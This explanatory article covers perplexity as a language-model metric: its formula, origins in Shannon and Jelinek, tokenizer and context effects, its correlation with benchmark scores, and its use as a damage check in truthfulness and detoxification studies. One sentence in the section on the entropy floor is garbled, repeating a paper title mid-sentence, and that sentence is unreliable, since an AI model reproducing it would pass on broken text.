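# Perplexity as a measure of language-model quality, and why it says little about behavioural alignment

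## What is perplexity and how is it computed?

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts unseen text. Lower is better, and a model that gave probability 1 to every next word would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value. Speech recognition researchers derived the measure from information theory in the 1970s, and developers of large language models still use it to follow training and compare models. Safety researchers also report it, usually to check that an intervention has not broken a model, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed basing limits on AI development partly on it. Perplexity measures only text prediction, so other measurements are needed to find out whether a model gives useful answers or declines to help with a crime.

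### Language models, base and tuned

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, given the text so far. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a program called a tokenizer splits the text into them before the model reads it. To generate text, the model picks a next token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. To compute perplexity, we instead give the model an existing text and use the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next.

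Training first adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the tokens in a very large body of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer or with more questions, since both are common in text. Developers who want an assistant therefore train it further. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on demonstrations, which pair requests with good responses. In preference training, people, or a model used in their place, choose the better of two responses, and training makes responses like the chosen one more likely. Many developers also train with rewards, for example for writing a program that passes its tests. A model that has had any of this further training is called a tuned model.

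Tuning is largely meant to improve behavioural alignment, which is how closely a model's responses and actions match what its developers and users intend. In practice, this mostly means helpfulness (how well responses serve the request) and harmlessness (how reliably the model avoids harmful responses and actions).

Developers compute perplexity on held-out text, which they keep out of training and use only for testing. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, that a model would be of little use if it captured its training data perfectly but did terribly on everything else. They add that the test text should resemble the text people will use the model on. A model for transcribing chemistry lectures should be tested on chemistry lectures, and a general-purpose model on a wide mixture of text.

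### The formula

Each token of the held-out text gets some probability from the model, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. That product shrinks with every further token, so it cannot compare a paragraph with a book. Perplexity corrects for length by taking one over the product and then the Nth root, where N is the number of tokens:

perplexity = (1 / P(text))^(1/N)

Software works with logarithms instead, because the product of thousands of probabilities is too small for a computer to store accurately. Writing pᵢ for the probability of token i given all the tokens before it:

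log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = exp(log-perplexity)

Log-perplexity is also called cross-entropy loss, and ordinary training on text reduces it. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits.

Take a text of four tokens to which a model gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8.

| Token | Probability | Negative log-probability (nats) |
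|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Whole text | 0.01 (product) | 4.605 (sum) |

The average is 4.605 / 4 = 1.151 nats, and exp(1.151) = 3.16. The fourth root of 1/0.01 is also 3.16. Half of the total loss comes from the third token. Perplexity rises sharply when a model gives a very low probability to the token that actually appears. If the model had given the third token a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, perplexity would have been 10, and with a probability of zero it would have been infinite.

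People often interpret a perplexity of k as the uncertainty of a choice among k equally likely options. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language whose only words are red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text in the language. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", although all three words remain possible at every step. They also compare three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, using a test set of 1.5 million words from the same newspaper. The model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. The model that used the previous word as context had a perplexity of 170, and the one that used the previous two words had a perplexity of 109.

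Treating a perplexity of k as a choice among k equally likely options is handy but misleading if taken literally. The chance of guessing the next word can be much higher than 1/k. In 1992 the lowest published perplexity on the Brown Corpus, a million words of varied American English, was about 247 per word, yet always guessing "the" would have been right about 7 percent of the time, far more often than one time in 247. A typical position in a text also doesn't have k plausible options. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that as the context gets longer, a growing share of tokens become almost perfectly predictable, while the model's uncertainty about the rest still varies widely. A perplexity of 10 can therefore come from many near-certain tokens and a few highly uncertain ones.

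Without a qualifier, "perplexity" here means a model's perplexity on held-out human text. Two different quantities use the same formula. Output perplexity is the score that a second, fixed model gives to text the tested model wrote, and training-data perplexity is the score of fine-tuning examples before the model trains on them.

### The floor under the number

No model can reach a perplexity of 1 on real text, because people do not write predictably enough. To see how much of the loss is the model's fault, suppose that the text comes from a random source with true probabilities p, and that the model's probabilities are m. The expected loss is the cross-entropy:

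H(p, m) = −Σ p(x) log m(x)

Adding and subtracting log p(x) inside the sum splits it in two:

H(p, m) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log (p(x) / m(x)) = H(p) + KL(p‖m)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the loss that even a predictor that knew the source perfectly would have. KL(p‖m) is the KL divergence from text to model, the average extra loss from predicting with m when the truth is p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and m match. Perplexity is the exponential of the sum of these two terms, so it equals exp(H(p)) times exp(KL(p‖m)).

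If the source of coloured words emits red 80 percent of the time and the other two 10 percent each, its entropy is 0.639 nats, so no model can have a long-run perplexity below 1.89. The model that gives each word a probability of one third has a loss of ln 3, or 1.099 nats. The difference of 0.460 nats is its KL divergence, which is the most a better model could remove from the loss.

For English nobody has p. A test gives the sum H(p) + KL(p‖m) and offers no way to tell how much belongs to each part, so a model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), for example, *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026)

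 puts the average loss on one corpus at 2.56 nats per token, which is a perplexity of about 12.9. The true floor for that corpus lies somewhere at or below this value. Differences are easier to interpret than levels. When two models with the same tokenizer read the same text, the entropy is common to both and cancels, so a gap of 0.1 nats between them estimates a gap of 0.1 nats in KL divergence.

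The theorem that lets researchers estimate these averages from one long text assumes that the statistics of the source do not change over time, but Jurafsky and Martin acknowledge that natural language violates this assumption.

### From Shannon's guessing game to speech recognition

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried to estimate how well English text can possibly be predicted by using people as predictors. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, and kept guessing each character until the guess was right. The possible characters were the 26 letters and the space. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject guessed 79 correctly on the first try.

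To relate these guesses to entropy, Shannon imagined that the subject had an identical twin who always guessed in the same order. The twin could rebuild the passage from a list of how many guesses each character took, so the list holds as much information as the passage. The list is much easier to analyse because most of its entries are 1. Shannon used the frequencies of the guess counts to derive upper and lower bounds on the entropy. With about 100 characters of context, these were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per character, compared with 4.76 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely. The bounds correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.5 and 1.5, the number of equally likely options per character. He warned that the sampling error was considerable and that the figures depend more on the type of text as the context grows.

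Language models can play the same game with much longer contexts. Scheibner and colleagues ran four models on web text and found losses within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context. The loss kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. On poetry, the loss was clearly higher and seemed to reach a plateau. The lowest achievable loss therefore probably differs by genre, and the measurements do not yet show what it is for web text. They are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character goes to zero as the context grows without limit, though the decline is slow and nobody has followed it that far.

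The term "perplexity" comes from speech recognition. Fred Jelinek's research group at IBM, influenced by Shannon, built recognisers that used a language model to decide which words a speaker had probably said, and the group needed a way to measure how hard a recognition task was. In 1977 Jelinek and colleagues showed by counterexample that neither vocabulary size nor branching factor, the number of words the grammar allows next, was an adequate measure. Two of the tasks they listed had almost the same vocabulary size, 1,000 and 1,011 words, but word perplexities of 21.11 and 6.41. A third had only 250 words but a perplexity of 7.74, so it was slightly harder than the task with 1,011.

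Jelinek's group used perplexity to measure the difficulty of a task, whereas developers now use the same formula to measure the quality of a model. Both uses are legitimate because perplexity depends on the text as well as the model. A perplexity value therefore means very little without a description of the test.

### When two figures cannot be compared

Perplexity depends most obviously on the test text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a simple statistical model trained on Shakespeare is nearly useless for predicting the *Wall Street Journal*, and even a strong modern model has a higher loss on poems than on encyclopedia articles. General-purpose test sets therefore mix sources. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reuses a test set from the training of the open model OLMo 3. Its 18,523 documents include web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, computer code and Wikipedia articles.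 Changing the proportions of these sources would change the average loss even if the model stayed the same.

Context length is less visible but can change perplexity a good deal. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once (1,024 for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019). The quick way to score a longer text is to cut it into separate blocks of that length, but then the model predicts the first tokens of each block with almost no context. The alternative is to let the blocks overlap and score only the new tokens in each. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* compares the two methods using the large version of GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Separate blocks give a perplexity of 19.44, while overlapping blocks that advance 512 tokens at a time give 16.44, which is 15 percent lower for the same model and text.

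Perplexity can also come out too low because of contamination, which means that some of the test text was in the training data. The model gives such text too high a probability. Contamination is hard to rule out when training sets are gathered from much of the web, but testing on recent text helps. Scheibner and colleagues included dated BBC news articles so that they could test models on text too new to have been in training. Jurafsky and Martin describe a milder form of the problem, in which developers repeatedly test on the same set and keep the changes that lower the score. This fits the model to that set even though they never train on it.

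The tokenizer causes the most confusion, because perplexity is an average per token and different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 50 nats on the same 100 bytes of text (a byte is one character in plain English). They assign the text the same probability, but one tokenizer splits it into 25 tokens and the other into 20.

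| | 25 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.5 nats |
| Perplexity | 7.39 | 12.18 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The model with fewer, longer tokens looks much worse, although it predicts equally well. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes this as a bias of token-level perplexity against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences. The usual remedy is bits per byte, which divides the total loss by a length that belongs to the text and not to the tokenizer:

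bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × (loss per token in nats / ln 2)

Some papers report the exponential of this, byte-level perplexity, which is 1.65 for both models above. These values are close to 1, and a small change in them corresponds to a much larger change in ordinary perplexity. *zip2zip* (2025), which tests a method for merging tokens while a model runs, reports a rise from 1.88 to 2.00 on multilingual web text for one small model. At four bytes per token, ordinary perplexity would rise from 12.5 to 16.

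Even bytes are a poor unit for comparing languages, because a Hindi letter takes three bytes in UTF-8 and an English letter takes one. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports bits per sentence on translations of the same sentences, which keeps the content constant.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) argues that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although researchers commonly describe it as independent. If it were independent, untrained models should all get the same score on the same text. An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so its bits per byte is the number of tokens per byte times the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. A vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes gives exactly 8 bits per byte, while a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens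 that average four bytes each gives about 3.6. A larger vocabulary reduces the number of tokens but increases the number of bits needed for each. On English web text, the paper found the lowest untrained score with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The lowest score came at 504 tokens for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. Vocabulary size is not the only factor, since untrained models using two released tokenizers, both with 200,000 tokens but built by different methods, differed by 0.88 bits per byte on English.

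These gaps between untrained models do not carry over directly to trained ones, because training changes how the models compare. Bits per byte still correctly measures how compactly a text can be encoded, but Schaeffer and Koyejo show that it measures the tokenizer and the model together. They also prove that no replacement can fix this completely, because no metric can at once score only the true distribution best, give identical predictions identical scores, and give all untrained models the same score. Ordinary perplexity is a fair comparison when the tokenizer, the test text and the context length all stay the same. The tokenizer normally does stay the same when researchers compare one model before and after tuning.

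## How well does perplexity predict what a model can do?

Perplexity predicts test scores well among base models of very different sizes. Models with lower perplexity generally do better on factual questions, coding problems and mathematics. The relationship is much weaker among models of similar size, and in one experiment those with lower perplexity tended to score worse.

### Why prediction should require knowledge

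A model can predict much of a text from grammar and common phrases alone, but predicting some tokens takes knowledge or skill. The token after "the chemical symbol for tungsten is" depends on a fact, and the last number in a worked calculation depends on the calculation. If a page shows a short program followed by its output, a model that can work out what the program does will predict the output much better than one that can't. Training text contains many such places, so a model trained only to predict should pick up knowledge and skills. But we can't infer from this how much skill comes with a given drop in loss, because a model can also lower its average loss by getting better at spelling, style or the layout of web pages.

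Researchers often make the argument in terms of compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use a model's probabilities to give likelier text a shorter code. The compressed length in bits then almost equals the model's total loss in bits. A model with a loss of 0.5 bits per byte could shrink a file to a sixteenth of its size, not counting the model itself. Some researchers have long believed that compressing well amounts to intelligence.

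Zip programs also compress text, and nobody thinks they understand it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper that ties understanding to predictive compression, replies that even a zip program is sensitive to some structure in the text, but accepts that compression alone doesn't settle what a system understands. So how closely compression and ability go together in language models is an empirical question.

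### The correlation across base models

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public base models on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. For each area they collected about 100 million characters or more of matching text: web pages, code from GitHub, and mathematics papers. To limit contamination, they chose the newest text they could get, from the second half of 2023 or shortly before it. They gave every model the same context length of 1,900 tokens and measured the loss in bits per character, which serves the same purpose as bits per byte.

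Huang and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of −0.93 between a model's average loss and its average score over all the benchmarks, where −1 would mean that all the models lie exactly on a falling straight line. Scores typically differed from the fitted line by 3.1 percentage points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. It was also strong for most single benchmarks, which surprised the researchers because changing the wording of a prompt can easily move a benchmark score by a couple of points.

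Only 19 of the study's 31 models were general-purpose models tested on every benchmark, and the rest were specialists in code or mathematics. In mathematics, the researchers left Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the fit because they gave suspiciously high probabilities to benchmark questions and had probably seen some of them in training. The exclusion is sensible, but it also shows that a benchmark score can rise well above what compression predicts. The study covered only short and medium contexts and only models that were already competent at the tasks. It left out tuned models because they are no longer optimised to predict arbitrary text.

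The test text also has to match the skill. When Huang and colleagues used web pages to predict mathematics scores, or code to predict knowledge scores, the correlation was much weaker. For MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. *Information Capacity* (2025) found that compression of English text tracked scores on MMLU, which is in English, much better than compression of Chinese text or code did. On a benchmark of Chinese exam questions, three models ranked in the same order as they did on compression of Chinese text. A single perplexity figure on mixed text can therefore hide large differences between a model's abilities.

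Later studies have found the relation again, though not always as a straight line. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the earlier coding test to newer code models and saw no clear correlation. They suspected that the benchmarks were too narrow and that many answers failed because of their format. On one benchmark, the test software could extract no code from 136 of one model's answers. They therefore trained each model briefly on at most 4,995 examples of properly formatted answers, and tested a wider range of languages and tasks. The loss then had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. On such a curve, equal drops in loss multiply the score by the same factor, so a given drop raises the score more when the loss is already low. A straight line fitted worse, with an error of 0.115 against 0.057, although one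 of these errors is apparently in scores and the other in their logarithms. There was little correlation without the extra training, which suggests that a base model's raw scores can be a poor measure of its ability even when its loss is a good one.

In the most recent large test, *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) measured how well 80 base models compressed 7,000 text samples from July 2026, including news, fiction, scientific papers and code. They then compared compression of the technical text with MMLU scores. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, was −0.884 (95 percent confidence interval −0.942 to −0.783). So the relation still holds for recent models on text that was probably new to them.

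However, these models range from half a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to more than 30 billion. Tan and colleagues found that a curve based on parameter count alone accounts for 91.5 percent of the variation in compression. Larger models also tend to score higher on benchmarks, so some of the correlation with MMLU may reflect size. A developer choosing between two similar models needs to know whether perplexity still helps when size is held roughly constant.

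### When models are of similar size

Schaeffer and Koyejo also looked at models that another researcher had trained with 85 different tokenizers. All used the same 24-layer network and the same documents in the same order, so they differed only in their tokenizer and in what follows from it, such as the number of parameters. Across these models, bits per byte had a correlation of +0.02 with scores on a grammar benchmark, −0.22 and −0.28 on two coding benchmarks, and −0.30 on school mathematics. Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Noise partly explains why the correlations are weak, since scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as they would between repeated runs.

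The mismatch also arises from how loss and accuracy are calculated. In a multiple-choice test, the loss on the correct answer depends on the total probability the model gives the listed options and on how it divides that probability among them, while accuracy depends only on the division. Suppose one model gives four options a combined probability of 4 percent, with three quarters of that on the correct one. Its loss on the correct answer is 5.1 bits. A second model gives the options 40 percent in total, divided equally. Its loss is only 3.3 bits, although its accuracy is no better than chance. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 49 released models and found that changing the tokenizer mostly changed the total probability of the options.

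Models with equal loss can also differ internally. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in hidden tokens, rather than predict the next one, in artificial text. They could compute the true probabilities of the sources that generated the text, so they knew the lowest possible loss. They then tested how useful the models' internal representations were for other tasks, usually by training a simple classifier on them.

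Models with nearly the same loss can differ in how well they perform other tasks. On one artificial language, where the lowest possible loss was 3.196, two models with the same architecture and 235 million parameters reached losses of 3.204 and 3.206. One was trained normally, and the other was trained with an extra objective meant to worsen its later performance without raising its loss. On two tasks that required identifying parts of the underlying grammar, a classifier was right 89.9 and 49.2 percent of the time with the normally trained model, but 83.1 and 42.3 percent with the other. Even without such an objective, larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points on three kinds of artificial text, and accuracy kept rising in longer training after the loss had stopped falling.

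Liu and colleagues connect these differences to how "flat" the loss is around a model's parameters, meaning how little it rises when the parameters change slightly. Flatter solutions did better on the later tasks, and the researchers prove that ordinary training drifts towards them once it has reached the lowest loss. The experiment has a narrow scope, though. Models very near the lowest possible loss make nearly the same predictions, so they would fill in text in nearly the same way, but they differ in how well they can do after further training. Nobody knows whether large models trained on real text are near enough to their lowest possible loss for this effect to matter much, but the result gives a reason to doubt that a base model's perplexity determines how well it will do after tuning.

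Zeng, Hui and colleagues tested this doubt on real text in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025). They took a model with 1 billion parameters and continued its training in 50 ways, each with up to 100 billion tokens. The variants differed in the mixture and filtering of the data and in the training objective, which was to predict the next token, to fill in missing stretches of text, or to do both. The researchers then fine-tuned every variant on three groups of tasks: common-sense reasoning, answering questions using retrieved documents, and answering them from memory.

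The 50 variants form 1,225 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the variant with the lower perplexity before fine-tuning performed better afterwards. They also tried other predictors, including a variant's score before fine-tuning when its prompt contained five solved examples of the document task. They then trained a classifier to combine five predictors and tested it on variants not used in training. The table shows the share of pairs each method ranked wrongly, averaged over 20 random divisions of the variants, where guessing would rank half the pairs wrongly.

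| Predictor | Common sense | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 69.4% | 63.4% | 66.9% |
| Score with five solved examples | 31.3% | 27.6% | 31.7% |
| Classifier combining five predictors | 24.7% | 27.3% | 24.7% |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on all three groups, whereas an uninformative measure should be right about half the time. The mixture of training objectives probably explains this. Ordinary perplexity measures next-token prediction, so it gives better scores to variants trained on that objective. If learning to fill in missing text prepared the models better for these tasks, perplexity would systematically rank the wrong variants higher. The results fit this explanation, because perplexity on missing stretches of text ranked between 61 and 70 percent of all pairs correctly. The classifier could still use ordinary perplexity, probably because a measure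 that is reliably wrong carries information.

The study by Zeng and colleagues shows that a correlation of −0.9 across models of all sizes does not guarantee that perplexity will pick the better of two similar models. Even the best predictor was wrong about a quarter of the time, and pairs with nearly equal performance were the hardest to rank. The study does not show that lower perplexity generally makes models worse. It covered small models that differed in unusual ways, and the error rates might be much lower among models that all learned to predict the next token. The tasks also had known answers, so the study leaves open how people would judge the responses of a tuned assistant.

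### Confident mistakes with low perplexity

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of models, perplexity can be low even when the answer is wrong. The paper uses a copying task in which the model reads a string of zeros and ones, followed by a stop symbol, and has to repeat the string exactly.

The theorem applies to decoder-only Transformers, the usual design for language models, if their method of representing token positions meets a mathematical condition. Most common methods do. The model must always output its most likely token. It must also copy some string correctly at every length, giving each correct next bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half. The software must keep probabilities from falling below some tiny positive value ε.

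The proof starts from an earlier result that such models are continuous. If an input is long enough, changing a small enough fraction of its symbols barely changes the model's output probabilities, provided the last symbol stays the same. If the model correctly copies a long string of N bits, flipping one bit changes only about 1/N of the input, so the probabilities barely change. The model still assigns higher probability to the bits of the original string, so it wrongly outputs that string instead of the altered one.

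We now score the altered string, the correct answer that the model failed to give. Its bits agree with the original everywhere except at the flip, so the model gives all but one of them a high probability. The flipped bit may get a very low probability, but its loss is at most −ln ε, and the average divides this by N:

log-perplexity of the altered string ≲ −ln(1 − γ) + (−ln ε)/N

As N grows, the last term goes to zero. Suppose the string has 1,000 bits, and the model assigns the flipped bit a probability of one in a million and every other bit 0.999. The flipped bit has a loss of 13.8 nats, but the log-perplexity is only 0.015 and the perplexity is 1.015. With 10,000 bits, the perplexity would be 1.002. If the model copies the original with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of the altered string approaches zero, the best possible value, even though the copy is still wrong.

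Veličković and colleagues score each bit after the model's own previous output, whereas an ordinary perplexity test supplies the correct previous text. The difference matters little here, because a few badly predicted tokens still barely change a long average. They also tried the task on a small Transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters. The original strings were all zeros, and the altered ones ended in a single 1. As the strings got longer, the perplexities of the two kinds of string generally moved closer together, while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the string too early.

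The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that misleading strings exist but not how often they occur in ordinary text. An ordinary test set isn't chosen to defeat the model, and frequent confident mistakes would noticeably raise the perplexity. One mistake that adds 13.8 nats of loss in every 20 tokens would roughly double it. The theorem is therefore consistent with the strong correlations across base models. It matters most when the correctness of a long text depends on a few tokens, such as a "not" in an instruction or one digit in a calculation. Veličković and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models often failed to find information in the middle of long documents, despite low overall perplexity on the same documents.

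Averaging is only part of the trouble. Perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy, even when there is just one token to predict. Consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions, is right with frequency a, and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ. Its log-perplexity is

−a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

Three such models show how the two quantities trade off.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
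|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.500 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.692 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 | 1.38 |

The model with 80 percent accuracy has a lower perplexity than the overconfident model with 90 percent. Each wrong answer adds 6.9 nats to the overconfident model's total loss, because it gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.001. As a result, its perplexity is almost the same as that of a coin toss. If it gave the same answers with 90 percent confidence, it would easily have the lowest perplexity.

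Veličković and colleagues draw curves of equal perplexity that show how much accuracy a model must gain to justify greater confidence. In our example, a model with 99.9 percent confidence would need an accuracy of about 92.8 percent to match the perplexity of the 80 percent model. A completely confident model would have to be right every time. Perplexity can also improve while accuracy falls. A model with 90 percent accuracy and 60 percent confidence has a perplexity of 1.74. If its confidence rises to 80 percent while its accuracy falls to 85 percent, its perplexity improves to 1.54.

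Real models are more confident in some answers than others, so the researchers also checked how perplexity and accuracy changed together during training. They trained a small Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths it had trained on, the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. Transformers are known to do poorly on this toy task at new lengths, so the reversal may be unusually sharp. But it suggests that even when a model's perplexity tracks its accuracy on familiar kinds of input, it may not do so on unfamiliar ones.

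## Why do safety studies report perplexity beside safety scores?

A change that breaks a language model can make it look safer. A model that answers every question with "I have no comment" never states a falsehood, and a model that writes gibberish never explains how to make a poison. Researchers who change a model to make it safer therefore need evidence that it kept its other abilities. Perplexity is one of the easiest measures to collect because it requires some ordinary text and one pass of the model over it, with no human raters or answer key.

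### Four quantities with the same name

Papers on safety use "perplexity" for at least four quantities. They differ in the text and in the model that scores it.

| Quantity | Text | Model that scores it | What a higher value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own perplexity | Held-out human text | The tested model | The model predicts this kind of text less well |
| Output perplexity | Text the tested model wrote | A second, fixed model | The writing is less predictable, perhaps because it is garbled, unusual or very short |
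| Training-data perplexity | Fine-tuning examples | The model before it trains on them | The examples are further from what the model already predicts |
| Prompt perplexity | The user's prompt | Usually a fixed model | The wording of the request is unusual |

Only the model's own perplexity and output perplexity serve as checks for damage, and they test different things. Researchers measure a model's own perplexity on existing text, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Output perplexity measures how well a second model predicts the first model's writing, so it also depends on what kinds of text the second model predicts well. Studies of watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in generated text, report output perplexity to show that the signal has not made the writing worse.

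Some researchers use training-data perplexity to predict how much a model will forget during fine-tuning. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) uses prompt perplexity as one of six measures of how complex the prompts in safety tests are. It uses GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of the prompts and of 26 small models' replies, so neither figure is the perplexity of a model under test.

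### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make models more truthful without retraining them. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. They gave LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, each question with a true or false answer and recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For each attention head, a component that carries information from one token to another, they trained a simple classifier on these activations to tell true answers from false ones. Most heads were of little use, but the best classifier was right 83.3 percent of the time.

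The method selects the heads with the best classifiers and, whenever the model generates a token, adds a fixed vector to the activations of each:

shift = α × σ × θ

Here θ is a direction in activation space. In the version that worked best, it points from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and α sets the strength of the intervention. As α grows, the model answers "I have no comment" more often, which counts as truthful. The main score therefore multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative.

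To see how much else had changed, the researchers measured cross-entropy on web text and the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the changed and original models. Unlike cross-entropy, which rises only if the predictions get worse, this KL divergence rises if they change at all. The table gives some of the results for LLaMA-7B, with perplexity calculated from the cross-entropy.

| Version | True | True × informative | Cross-entropy | Perplexity | KL divergence |
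|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 30.5% | 2.16 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Shift in a random direction | 32.3% | 31.2% | 2.19 | 8.9 | 0.02 |
| Shift in the best heads | 45.1% | 42.3% | 2.41 | 11.1 | 0.27 |
| Shift in individually chosen activations | 55.3% | 39.2% | 4.01 | 55.1 | 1.95 |

The last version has the highest share of true answers, but its perplexity is more than six times the original model's, a clear sign of damage. Its answers were also less informative. Dividing the product by the share of true answers implies that about 71 percent of them were informative, against 94 percent when the shift was confined to the best heads.

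Checks of perplexity and informativeness can give different results. In another comparison, ordinary fine-tuning and inference-time intervention could each learn from only 5 percent of the questions. Fine-tuning raised the share of true answers to 47.1 percent and slightly lowered the cross-entropy, from 2.16 to 2.10. The intervention reached 49.1 percent but raised the cross-entropy to 2.48. Judged by perplexity, only the intervention damaged the model. But the fine-tuned model scored only 36.1 percent on the combined measure of truth and informativeness, against 43.5 percent for the intervention, so it had become much less informative.

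The fine-tuned model had a low cross-entropy because the researchers had trained for it. They alternated between training on the questions and ordinary training on the same web text collection that they used for the test. Li and colleagues report that cross-entropy and KL divergence rose drastically without the ordinary training. It protected the model's predictions on web text but did not keep its answers informative.

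It is also hard to say how large a rise in perplexity is too large. When the researchers applied the intervention to Vicuna, a tuned version of LLaMA, its perplexity doubled from about 14 to 29, but its combined score also rose, from 51.5 to 74.0 percent. LLaMA-7B did somewhat better with the intervention on three other question-answering benchmarks, including a rise from 35.7 to 40.2 percent on MMLU. The researchers suspect that the MMLU score rose because the benchmark is similar to TruthfulQA, but the model had at least not lost its knowledge. Perplexity helped to identify one badly damaged version but was much less useful for choosing among the others.

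### Detoxification and dialect

Studies of detoxification, which tries to stop models from producing insults, threats and hate speech, use the model's own perplexity in much the same way. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a large collection of web pages, then trained new versions on filtered copies of the collection (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021). The filter relied on Perspective API, a widely used classifier that estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic, and a stricter threshold removed more documents.

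To measure toxicity, the researchers had each version continue every prompt 25 times and counted how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for toxicity. They measured loss separately on web pages with low and high toxicity scores.

| Toxicity threshold for training text | Documents kept | Toxic continuation, non-toxic prompts | Loss on least toxic pages | Loss on most toxic pages | Loss on Wikipedia |
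|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |

The loss rose most on toxic pages, by 0.9 nats with the strictest filter, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.5. Much of that rise is intended, since a model that rarely produces insults should give them a low probability. A rise in perplexity can therefore indicate success or damage, depending on the text. The smaller rises on harmless pages and on Wikipedia are harder to justify this way. Overall, the strictest filter raised the loss to roughly that of an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters.

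Human raters hardly noticed the difference. They judged 98 percent of the original model's continuations comprehensible, compared with 97 percent of the most strictly filtered model's, and judged 98 percent of both models' continuations grammatical. But accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of prediction over long passages, fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. The loss reflected a real decline that people could not see in short samples.

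Welbl and colleagues also compared losses on Wikipedia sentences about different groups of people and found that filtering raised the loss for every group, but by different amounts. The original model had almost equal losses on text about female and male actors, at 3.414 and 3.412, but after filtering the loss was higher for the women. Among the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterwards.

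The researchers saw a similar effect with dialect. The original model already had a higher loss on tweets in African-American English (5.53) than on tweets in White-aligned English (4.77), the literature's term for the language of tweets statistically associated with white users, and filtering widened the gap.

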